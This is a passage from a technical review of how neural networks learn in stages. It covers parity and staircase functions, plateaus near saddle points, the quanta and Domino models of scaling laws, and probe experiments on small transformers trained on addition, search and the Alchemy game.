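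A network can therefore make real progress during a plateau without learning an intermediate skill. Computing the parity of only two or three of the hidden bits wouldn't help it, and halfway through training it has only somewhat larger weights on all the relevant inputs. Gradual change inside a network before a sudden improvement is good evidence that the improvement was long in preparation, but further evidence is needed to show that the network was learning component skills during that time.

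Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, examine the shape of the loss that produces such delays. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, the parameters give the position and the loss gives the height. The paper shows that hard functions need not create bad local minima, which are hollows from which every small step leads uphill. It studies tree tensor networks, which combine inputs through a tree of multiplications and can represent parity exactly. For every function such a network can represent, it proves that a local minimum is also a global one, provided no other parameters for the same function have a smaller overall size. From any point that is not a global minimum, some path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill.

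Yet parity remains hard for gradient descent, because the lower bound on learning from noisy averages applies to these networks too. The likely obstacle is a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. For parity with d inputs, Furman and colleagues find a saddle point so flat that a move of size ε away from it lowers the loss by at most about ε^(d/2). With 20 inputs and a move of 0.1, that is on the order of one ten-billionth. A downhill path exists, but its slope is almost undetectable. They prove that the flat region exists, but they don't prove that it accounts for the whole learning time, and ordinary networks can also have bad local minima.

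### Hierarchies that need deep networks

The leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant variables. If only four of 100 inputs matter, finding them is the main difficulty, because combining four known variables is easy. If hundreds of inputs matter, a network may find them all quickly and still have to learn which of the many possible products to form. Two results from 2026 deal with functions of this kind, where each stage builds on the output of the previous one.

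In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) considers examples that each have many yes-or-no labels. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and each harder label is an easy function of simpler ones. In binary addition, for example, each column adds two digits and an incoming carry, and its outgoing carry is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1. If every digit and carry is a label, each carry depends directly on only three simpler labels, even if the last carry depends on hundreds of input bits through the earlier carries.

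Daniely proves that a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before, can learn all the labels. The number of examples and the training time grow only polynomially with the number of labels and inputs. The algorithm trains one layer at a time. The first layer learns the simplest labels, which makes the next level of labels an easy function of the network's output. Several more layers then make those outputs more definite, because the next level may not be easy to learn otherwise. The algorithm needs no information about which labels are simple, and the proof holds for any distribution of inputs.

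For any circuit of reasonable size, Daniely can construct a set of labels that makes the circuit learnable in this way. The circuit could even compute a cryptographic function, which would probably be impossible to learn from its final output alone. The simpler labels are essential, and the theorem requires every example to come with all of them. Daniely notes that a real training image of a dog usually has the label "dog" or "animal", but not both.

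The labels don't have to match the circuit's steps exactly. In a second result, Daniely models a human teacher's brain as a circuit of simple units arranged in levels. The teacher can't report what any single unit does, but supplies many labels, each a majority vote over a random selection of units from one level. With enough of these labels at every level, the hierarchy is again learnable. Daniely speculates that the huge variety of human-made labels and text on the internet may help deep learning for a similar reason.

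*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) uses a single label that contains the intermediate terms, as in a staircase. For eight inputs, one of its functions is a weighted sum of the pairs x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈, the products of four x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, and the product of all eight. Each longer product is two products from the previous level multiplied together. With d inputs there are log₂ d levels, so 1,024 inputs require ten.

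A network with a fixed number of layers, smooth units and weights that aren't too large can't approximate these functions once d is large enough, however it is trained. Ren and colleagues show that such a network behaves almost like a polynomial whose terms each multiply relatively few inputs, while at least a third of the function's weight lies on products of √d or more inputs. A network with slightly more than log₂ d layers can represent the functions and learn them efficiently.

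At each layer, the learning procedure forms every product of up to two features it already has, keeps those that help predict the label, and discards the rest. With 1,024 inputs, it tests about 2.1 million candidates per layer, out of 2^1024 possible products. If the label contained only the product of all the inputs, no pair would help predict it, and the search would end at the first layer.

This network has the multiplications built in, and its training sets one weight at a time and resets small weights to zero. Ren and colleagues leave open whether ordinary gradient descent on a standard deep network would build the same hierarchy.

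### Showing the network the intermediate steps

Training data can also show the intermediate steps separately from the final answer. For language models, these written-out steps are called a chain of thought. If the hidden positions are 3, 17, 42 and 80, a chain for parity can list the running parities: bit 3 alone, then bits 3 and 17, then bits 3, 17 and 42, then all four. Given the previous entry, the network has to find only one new position at each step.

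*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 proof by Kim and Suzuki that a transformer can learn parity efficiently from chains of this kind. In that proof, the trained network must still write out the steps before answering. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that it can also learn to answer without them. Training begins with the full chain and removes the first remaining entry in each phase. Once the first entry is gone, the network must produce the second directly from the input, and so on until it produces the final parity in one pass.

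Their proof uses k phases, each with on the order of d³ examples times a logarithm. This is no improvement for four hidden bits, which take about d³ steps to learn directly. The phases help with longer parities because the exponent no longer grows with k. For 12 hidden bits among 100, direct learning would take about 10²² steps by the earlier formula, while the 12 phases need about 12 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

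The network in the proof is a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Its MLP already computes whether a sum is odd or even, so it has to learn only which bits to add up. Tsilivis and colleagues ran an experiment with an ordinary two-layer network that lacked this built-in ability. They trained it on 25 bits, of which 12 were relevant, with 10% of the labels wrong. They supplied the running parities as extra inputs during training, then tested the network with those inputs blank. The network learned the task when the extra inputs were blanked out one at a time during training, but not when it was trained without them. Training on a random mixture of all the stages also worked, so the network needed the intermediate parities but didn't need to see them in order from easy to hard.

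The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers. Suppose a model reasons by choosing hidden positions one after another, with about d options each time. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, calculate that its chance of producing a fully correct chain for k bits is on the order of d^(−(k+1)), where the extra factor comes from having to stop at the right point. A model that has already learned a chain of a given length needs only about d attempts to extend it by one step. Training on chains of increasing length therefore adds the attempts needed for each step instead of multiplying them. Bu and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified transformer, and that it also works to reveal part of a long chain as a hint and gradually shorten the hint. They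 assume that the model starts with similar probabilities for all permitted options. A model that gave almost no probability to one of the correct steps could still get stuck there.

In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained an existing language model with about a billion parameters by showing it most of a solution at first and less as it improved. The task required a chain of 16 linked parities, which random guessing gets right about once in 65,536 attempts. The model learned the task in fewer than 700 rounds with 1,024 training examples. When it was instead trained on complete solutions and then with standard reinforcement learning, it failed to learn the task and earned only the small reward for answers in the right format. Amani and colleagues give a simplified argument for the difference, not a proof.

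### Random inputs and layerwise training

The difficulty of learning parity depends on the bits being independent and evenly balanced. Suppose instead that each bit is 0 three quarters of the time. If bit 3 is one of the four hidden bits, the parity is even in 56% of the examples where bit 3 is 0 and in 44% of those where it is 1. For an irrelevant bit, the two percentages are equal. Each relevant bit is therefore correlated with the label on its own, and this correlation doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows, so the network can find the bits without simpler terms in the label. Real text and images have many such imbalances, so a skill that looks like parity in theory may be much easier to learn in practice.

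The results on the leap also assume that the network sees a new example at every step. Developers often reuse training data, and Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reuse lowers the number of examples needed to learn a function of leap L from about d^(L−1) to about d^(L/2) when L is at least 2. For the parity of four bits, the network would need about d² examples instead of about d³.

Layerwise training makes the proofs manageable because the earlier layers are finished before each new stage begins. In practice, developers usually train all the layers together, so later layers can influence what earlier ones learn. For example, Barak and colleagues found that a deep network learned parity almost perfectly when they trained all its layers together, but did no better than guessing when they trained it one layer at a time.

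## Simplified models of plateaus and of many skills learned in turn

In a staircase function, learning the early terms speeds up learning the later ones. But a network can also learn in stages, with long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, when what it learns early has no effect on what it learns later. The clearest case is a network simple enough that its training can be solved exactly.

### Stages without stepping stones

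Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a network with two layers of weights and only linear units. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it cannot learn parity, but its training still has plateaus.

Suppose the inputs are names of animals and plants, and the outputs are properties such as "can move" or "has feathers". The data then contain several patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. A strong pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Let σ be the strength of a pattern in the data and s the strength with which the network currently reproduces it. Here s is the product of two weights, a in the first layer and b in the second, and gradient descent changes each in proportion to the other:

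da/dt = b(σ − ab), db/dt = a(σ − ab).

If the two weights start out equal, it follows that

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

Progress is slow at first because s is small: a small weight in either layer weakens the push on the other. It slows down again at the end because σ − s is small. The result is an S-shaped curve that starts at s₀ and reaches half its final height at

t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ).

With s₀ = 0.001, a pattern with σ = 4 reaches half its final strength after about 1.04 units of time, and one with σ = 1 after about 3.45. When the stronger pattern has reached 90% of its final strength, the weaker one is still at about 1% of its own. The loss therefore falls, stays almost flat for a while, and falls again.

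Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* that a network with a single layer has no such delay. On the same data, it would follow ds/dt = σ − s, so s would grow fastest at the start. Both patterns would reach half their final height after 0.69 units of time. The second layer causes both the delay and the gap between the two patterns.

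The two-layer network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, but the finer distinction doesn't depend on the broad one. The equation for the weaker pattern, which is the finer distinction, doesn't contain the strength of the stronger pattern. The network would therefore learn the weaker pattern at exactly the same point in training even if the stronger one were absent from the data.

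This independence is exact only for special starting weights, which give each pattern its own direction in the hidden layer. With ordinary random weights, the patterns compete, which delays learning somewhat. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, and networks with nonlinear units. The formula described both reasonably well, though they warned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

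### From one saddle point to the next

The plateaus in this network occur near saddle points. If all the weights are zero, the gradient for every weight is also zero, so the weights don't change. Once the network has learned the strong pattern, it is near a second saddle point because the weights for the weak pattern are still close to zero. A linear network has no local minima apart from the best solution, so small deviations eventually carry the network away from each saddle point.

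Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to other kinds of network. They start from the fact that a small network fits inside a larger one. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero to the best one-unit network leaves the function it computes unchanged, and in many architectures the slope of the loss is still zero. But changing the second unit's weights can now lower the loss further, so the best one-unit solution is usually a saddle point in the larger network. The same construction works for adding a third unit to the best two-unit network, and so on.

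Paths also connect these saddle points. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and the network still acts as if it had one fewer unit. Training can therefore lead from a solution that needs one unit to one that needs two, with a plateau near each. The units are neurons in a fully connected network, small image filters in a convolutional network, and heads in an attention layer. In this theory, a "simpler" solution is one that needs fewer units, which needn't correspond to a skill that can be tested separately.

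For this to happen, one unit or one pattern has to grow well before the others. Zhang and colleagues find two possible reasons. In linear networks, the data causes the gap, because stronger patterns grow faster. In a simplified kind of attention layer, the starting weights cause it, because a head that is already ahead grows much faster than the rest. The simplest equation with this property is dv/dt = v². A weight v that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 after 99 units of time, while one that starts at 0.008 reaches only about 0.04 in the same time.

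Simulations confirmed that the two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the data and the network. When the patterns in the data were equally strong, a linear network had only its initial plateau and then learned them all together, while the attention layer kept its later plateaus, though they became shorter. Adding heads also shortened the attention layer's plateaus, because the largest starting weights were then closer together. Adding units to the linear network had little effect.

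Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both. At moderate sizes, the plateaus faded but the networks still went through roughly the same sequence of increasingly complex solutions, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out learning in stages. A linear network could skip the first plateau and still have later ones if its starting weights were large but contained only a few patterns. The number of plateaus is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of skills in a task.

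The results on saddle points cover deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between these points covers only two-layer networks and doesn't apply to every type of unit. Networks that use tanh, a common smooth nonlinearity, probably don't train this way in general.

### The quanta model

The loss curves of large language models usually look smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggested that such a curve may be the sum of a huge number of small, sudden steps. In their model, predicting text requires many discrete skills called quanta, such as knowing a fact or continuing a number sequence. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first. The frequencies follow a power law, so that a random example requires the kth most common quantum with probability

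p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

If α is 0.5, the 100th quantum is a thousand times rarer than the first, because 100^1.5 = 1,000. The early quanta therefore reduce the loss a great deal and the later ones very little. Once the network has learned n of them, the remaining loss comes from examples that require the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the unlearned quanta gives

remaining loss ∝ n^(−α).

With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in learned skills, from 100 to 10,000, cuts the remaining loss tenfold, because 100^0.5 = 10. Another tenfold cut requires a total of one million learned skills. The network learns each skill suddenly, but the resulting drop is too small to see in the total loss.

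Two further assumptions turn this into scaling laws. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the remaining loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), where S is the number of training steps. For α = 0.5, these exponents are −1/2 and −1/3.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data designed to match its assumptions. The data mixed 500 parity tasks, each using 3 of 100 random bits, with extra inputs to indicate which task applied. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. On each task, the loss of a small network stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The network learned the tasks approximately in order of frequency. Networks that were larger or had more training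 data learned additional tasks, also in roughly this order. A smooth loss curve can therefore be the average of hundreds of sudden improvements, at least when the data consist of separate tasks.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) replaced the network with a model that already contains all the parity functions. For each function, the model adjusts only two weights, whose product determines how strongly it uses that function. Each skill then follows the same S-curve as a pattern in the linear network, with the skill's frequency replacing the pattern's strength. A real network also has to discover the parity functions, so the researchers slowed the curves by a constant factor of 22, which they fitted to a two-layer network trained on a single task. The model then predicted when each of five tasks would emerge in a network trained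 on all of them.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that does not assume ready-made skills. The function to learn is a weighted sum of many parts. Each part depends on the inputs along a single direction, and the directions are at right angles to each other. The proof shows that a two-layer network learns these directions almost independently. It finds each one abruptly, and parts with larger weights come first. If the weights decrease as a power law, so does the total loss.

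The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of the six smaller Pythia models fell as N^(−0.083). On their theory, the frequencies of the quanta should then fall as k^(−1.083). To estimate these frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same skill for them. Some groups looked like skills, including one for continuing number sequences. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

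Any exponent between −1.04 and −1.44 would thus fit the measurement. Learning a hundred times as many skills would cut the remaining loss by 17% with an exponent of −1.04 and by 87% with −1.44, so the test could hardly have failed. The grouping also relied on the assumption that each token needs only one skill. But on most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that these tokens need several skills or that the models learn skills gradually.

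Power laws can also arise without quanta. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports them for transformers trained to predict random walks between linked points, even when the data contained no power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two statistical properties of text to explain how loss falls with more data. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) trace the exponents to general features of language models. For example, they argue that loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. On this view, skill frequencies mainly affect the size of the loss and hardly affect how steeply it falls.

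*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model to derive a formula for how model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the loss. But a smooth power law is weak evidence that a model learns discrete skills, and no evidence that those skills build on one another.

### The Domino effect

The quanta model assumes that a skill ten times as rare takes ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and it began to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect, because one skill starts to develop when the previous one is complete.

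The training method probably explains this. Liu and colleagues used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts each parameter's step size to the recent size of its gradients. The effect is easier to see in sign gradient descent, a more extreme variant that moves every parameter by the same distance and uses the gradient only to choose between up and down. At first, the common task has a much larger gradient, so it determines the direction for nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned that task, the task's gradient almost vanishes and the rare task determines the directions. The network then learns the rare task at full speed, because the size of the gradient doesn't affect the size of the steps.

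Liu and colleagues describe this process with three models, each simpler than the one before. The Geometry model represents each skill as a direction in parameter space, and the skill's level is how far training has moved the parameters in that direction. In simulations of two skills, the learning time of the rare skill grew in proportion to its rarity with ordinary gradient descent. With sign gradient descent, it never exceeded about twice that of the common skill, and the result with Adam fell in between. If there are more skills than parameters, some directions must overlap, so progress on one skill raises or lowers the level of others.

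The Resource model leaves out the parameters and divides each update among the skills. If uᵢ is the part of skill i still to be learned and pᵢ its frequency, then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ stands for the part of the update lost to noise and other waste. A skill's share depends on how common it is and how much of it remains. Suppose one skill is ten times as common as another. When the common skill has reached 99%, the rare one has reached about 37%, so the dominoes overlap. If the first skill is a thousand times as common, the second has reached less than 1%.

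The Domino model is the limiting case in which skills differ hugely in frequency and there is no waste. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes the same amount of time, so it finishes the nth skill after a time proportional to n. In the quanta model, this time is proportional to n^(α+1).

The two models therefore predict that the loss falls at different rates during training. Liu and colleagues write the frequencies as k^(−α), so their α is 1 larger than the quanta model's. The table uses the quanta model's convention with α = 0.5, which Liu and colleagues would write as α = 1.5.

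| | Quanta model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the nth skill | n^1.5 | n |
| Remaining loss with N parameters | N^(−0.5) | N^(−0.5) |
| Remaining loss after S steps | S^(−0.33) | S^(−0.5) |
| Remaining loss after 100 times as many steps | 22% | 10% |

When Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity tasks with several settings of Adam, the best settings gave exponents between the two predictions. Results from language models don't settle the matter either. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponent is 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. For a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quanta model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34, so the published 0.28 is closer to the quanta model. But other researchers refitted the same results and got 0.37 for data, which is closer to the Domino model.

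If frequencies fall as 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do, the Geometry model matches the parameter exponent better than the simpler quanta and Domino models. Simulations of the Geometry model gave an exponent of about 0.34, while the other two predict 0. The match may be a coincidence, since the simulations involved only 1,000 skills with random directions.

### Models in which one skill helps another

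Of these models, the Domino model behaves most as if it were building on earlier skills, but its earlier skills delay the later ones. Removing the common task from the training data would let the network learn the rare one sooner, whereas removing a skill that the rare task depended on would slow its learning. In the linear network and the solvable version of the quanta model, removing one skill would not change when the others are learned. Michaud and colleagues listed this independence as a limitation of the quanta model and suggested that real skills may form a hierarchy.

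Liu and colleagues tested for real dependence between skills by training a network on three parity tasks that appeared equally often. The first used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four. The network began to learn the third task just after it had mastered the other two. This could have been another Domino effect, since four-bit parity has a weaker gradient at the start. To check, they replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard and equally common but shares no bits with the first two tasks. The network learned this task much later than it had learned the original third task.

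The comparison is good evidence that the first two tasks helped with the third, but it doesn't show how. The network may have combined the two answers it already had, or it may only have benefited from having already identified the four bits that mattered. Finding those bits is the difficulty that the leap measures. The Resource model doesn't explain the help either. To reproduce it, Liu and colleagues multiplied the third task's learning rate by a factor that is zero while either of the other tasks is completely unlearned. With factors of this kind, researchers have to supply the prerequisites, and the Resource model can then show what follows from them. In one simulated chain of three skills, for example, the rarest came first and the most common last.

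Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a much larger benefit with longer parities. They trained networks on four simple tasks, each the parity of a different set of four bits out of 64, and a composite task, the parity of all 16 bits. Of 40 networks trained this way, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 trained on the composite task alone did, even though they saw five times as many composite examples for the same total. When the simple tasks were included, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task faster and more reliably than networks with one. This would make sense if the first layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and leave open whether practical tasks have prerequisites this strong.

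The newest version of the quanta model, in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), includes prerequisites from the start. In this version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its complexity divided by its frequency, and its complexity depends on what the network has already learned. For example, x⁸ is easier to learn for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times. But a skill can still be learned before a simpler one that would have made it easier, for example if it is three times as complex but five times as common.

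They tested this with pairs of tasks. The parent task was a parity, and the child task was the NAND of the parent's answer and the parity of some other bits. NAND gives 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. Unlike with parity, knowing only one of the two answers helps predict the result, because if that answer is 0, the result is 1 whatever the other answer is. In a related experiment with 32 such combinations, the loss on one task plateaued at almost exactly the level expected of a network that has learned only one of the two parts, then dropped when the network learned the other.

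When child tasks were only slightly more common than parent tasks, the networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first. The networks may have learned the parents first only because the child tasks involve more bits, but the second result shows that they could learn child tasks without first mastering the parent task. Whether they build on the parent may therefore depend on how often each task appears in the training data, even when the functions stay the same.

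## Small transformers trained on tasks whose parts are known

The height at which a loss curve flattens sometimes lets researchers infer which part of a task the network has learned. For tasks with a textbook method, they can also use probes to test inside the network for each of the method's intermediate results, such as the carries in addition, while the loss is still flat.

### Features that form before the loss falls

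*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers, each on one of ten such tasks. The tasks included binary addition and multiplication, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and breadth-first search, which visits linked points in order of their distance from a starting point. No network saw the same example twice, so the plateaus differ from grokking, in which a network memorises its examples long before it generalises.

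The researchers tried many model sizes and settings at each of a series of compute budgets and kept the lowest loss. On six of the ten tasks, the best loss improved little over a wide range of budgets and then fell steeply. At first, it was almost flat in four of these tasks, including addition, and fell slowly in multiplication and breadth-first search. When they held model size fixed, the other tasks with linked points also showed two clear phases. Single training runs had similar plateaus. The largest-sum task had no plateau with lists of 8 numbers but developed one with longer lists.

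Probes detected several intermediate results before the loss fell steeply, which Naidu and colleagues call quiet features. These included the carries in addition and multiplication and the queue of nodes still to be visited in breadth-first search. Other features, which they call loud, appeared only as the loss fell.

In binary addition, a network can compute something useful without lowering its loss much. Each output bit except the last is the parity of the column's two digits and its incoming carry, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that has computed the carry but uses only one of the digits therefore can't predict the bit better than chance. The last output bit is the final carry, so a network can lower its loss a little by computing carries before it can add. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) proves that a simplified network with small starting weights can similarly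 find every relevant direction in its input while its loss is still close to that of always outputting zero.

The probes themselves could also have computed the carries. The carry into the fifth column is 1 exactly when the numbers formed by the four lowest digits of each input add up to 16 or more, and a linear probe can check this with a weighted sum of the digits. Naidu and colleagues compared their probes with probes on an untrained network, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the probes computed the carries.

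Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give an example of how far a probe can mislead. Their transformers had to find one digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the digit's position, counted from zero on the right, the answer is

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

that is, N divided by B^D, rounded down, and then reduced to its remainder after division by B. At the place in the network that corresponds to D in the prompt, probes could read N/B^D almost perfectly, and they did fairly well even before training. The researchers then replaced what the answer positions read from this place with activity from another prompt. If the other prompt had a different D, the answer changed to match it in 99.8% of cases. If it had a different N or B, the answer never changed. The quotient was there to be read, but the answer positions took only D.

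Naidu and colleagues tested whether their finished networks used the features by removing them. If a probe reads w·x + b from the network's activity x, they replaced x with

x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²)w,

which is the nearest activity that leaves the probe undecided. For comparison, they also removed a random direction.

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
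| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.030 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.046 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next digit of first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next digit of first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next digit of first number | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0032 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
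| Breadth-first search | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Removing the carry direction in 16-bit addition multiplied the loss by about forty million, to 0.031, so the network clearly used that direction. But each wrong bit has a loss of at least 0.69, so the network must still have got at least about 95% of the bits right. Much of the carry information evidently remained, perhaps in other layers or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

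The results for the next digit of the first number are harder to explain. Removing it had no effect at 16 bits, made the network worse than guessing at 32 bits, and did moderate damage at 64. No network can add numbers without their digits, so the 16-bit network must have had another way to get this one. Each length had its own separately trained network, and these may have learned different solutions.

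The features also didn't reliably appear in the order that the textbook method uses them. Some pairs seemed to appear together, even though the method computes one from the other. On the addition task, the probes succeeded first on the early columns, as expected if each carry builds on the one before. On breadth-first search, they succeeded first on the later positions, possibly because the queue is nearly empty by then.

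Many quiet features also again became harder to read in networks trained with budgets beyond the phase change. These networks may have stored the same information differently or stopped using it, but Naidu and colleagues didn't investigate which. Either way, ablating a trained network can't show whether learning carries early made addition easier to learn. To test that, researchers would have to stop the network from learning carries during the plateau.

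### Supplying part of the solution

An easier, opposite approach is to give the network part of the solution and see whether the plateau disappears. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* did this with a one-layer transformer that reads 16 numbers. It must output the first number, then the sum of the first and second, the sum of the second and third, and so on, keeping only the remainder after division by 17.

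The network soon copied the first number correctly but got the sums wrong. Within about 50 steps it was also repeating itself, with about 80% of its outputs matching the next one. Its internal activity at different output positions pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Meanwhile, its attention gradually shifted towards the numbers it needed to add. This shift was substantial between steps 50 and 150, even though the loss barely changed.

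When the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct numbers by ten from the start of training, the network learned sooner and its internal activity was less uniform. When they multiplied that attention by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted longer. They also gave new networks the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained one, held these fixed, and trained the rest from a random start. These networks learned without a noticeable plateau. Giving a network only a trained MLP or only trained embeddings didn't remove the plateau.

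The correct attention pattern therefore helps the network learn the full task. There is no such evidence for copying the first number, which may just be the easiest output. The same is true of many partial solutions in the other tasks, such as the repetitive sequences a network produces at first when learning to count how often each number occurs.

Baherwani and colleagues found the same bottleneck in a task with 16 input bits and 16 outputs, each the parity of three of the inputs. The loss fell in steps as the network learned one output after another, and each drop came when the network learned which bits to attend to for that output. Different runs learned the outputs in different orders, as one would expect if learning one output didn't help the network learn the others. With a push to attend to the correct bits, the network learned the whole task almost at once.

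In another of their tasks, each cell in a row changes colour according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Making the row longer doesn't change this rule, but it gives the network more cells to search through. With 512 cells, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, however long the row was.

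In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to fill in missing entries in 7-by-7 tables of numbers. Within each table, every row was a mixture of the same two patterns, so the visible entries contained information about the missing ones. For about 15,000 steps, the network copied the visible entries and filled the gaps with values close to zero, and then its error fell suddenly.

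Before the error fell, attention contributed almost nothing. Making every head attend equally to all entries left the error on missing entries at 0.22, as did transplanting the finished network's attention weights into the step-4,000 checkpoint. After the error fell, many heads attended to entries in the same row or column. Making their attention uniform at this point returned the error on missing entries to the plateau level, but the network still copied visible entries fairly well.

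To find out which parts caused the delay, Gopalani and colleagues reset one kind of component at a time and retrained it, keeping the others fixed at their final values. The MLPs and the token embeddings, which represent the numbers themselves, learned without a plateau. The attention layers had a shorter plateau than in normal training. The positional embeddings, which represent where each number stands in the table, took longest, improving suddenly just before step 40,000. They may have taken so long because they had to match attention layers that could no longer adapt.

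The transplant probably failed for a related reason. Heads that pick out rows and columns are of little use if the network doesn't yet represent rows and columns, and the positional embeddings grouped entries by column only after the fall. The token embeddings, however, were close to their final arrangement well before the fall. Copying visible entries may have helped the network learn what each number means, which it also needs for filling the gaps, but the experiment doesn't show that this saved time. Training a network only on the missing entries, to see whether it takes longer, would test this directly.

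### Composing rules and taking them apart

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about two million parameters on several versions of Alchemy, a game about potions that change stones. Each network in the earlier experiments learns one fixed rule, but the rules of Alchemy differ from one game to the next, and the network has to work them out from examples in its prompt. Eight stones sit at the corners of an imaginary cube. The potions come in three pairs, and the two in each pair move a stone in opposite directions along one dimension of the cube.

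In one version, the prompt leaves out all examples for one pair of potions, and the network has to predict what a missing potion does. The remaining examples split the cube into two separate halves, and the correct stone is always in the half opposite the starting stone. Saha and colleagues wrote the network's accuracy as a product:

P(correct) = P(one of the eight stones) × P(correct half, given one of the eight) × P(correct stone, given the correct half).

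The network first learned to choose one of the eight stones out of 108 possible ones. Its probability of choosing the exact stone, given that it chose from the correct half, then rose well before its probability of choosing from the correct half, the reverse of the order one might expect.

The network can take a shortcut using the stones' reward values, which follow a fixed pattern around the cube that helps to identify the starting stone's three neighbours. Only one neighbour is in the correct half, so a network that picks a neighbour at random chooses the correct half a third of the time, and whenever it does, it also has the correct stone. The middle factor did dip below 50% at this stage. The network had learned to find neighbours, a skill that doesn't appear in the formula. A product of accuracies can thus give the exact score without showing the steps the network takes.

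Two further versions compare putting rules together with taking them apart. In the composition version, the prompt shows the effect of each individual potion, and the network must predict the result of two to five potions in a row. The number of potions made no noticeable difference to how fast the network learned. In the decomposition version, the examples show only sequences of two to five potions, and the network must predict the effect of a single potion. Longer sequences delayed learning considerably. The network soon learned to choose among the eight stones, but its accuracy then stayed at 12.5%, which is chance. Once it had learned which four stones a potion can lead to, it quickly learned the exact answer.

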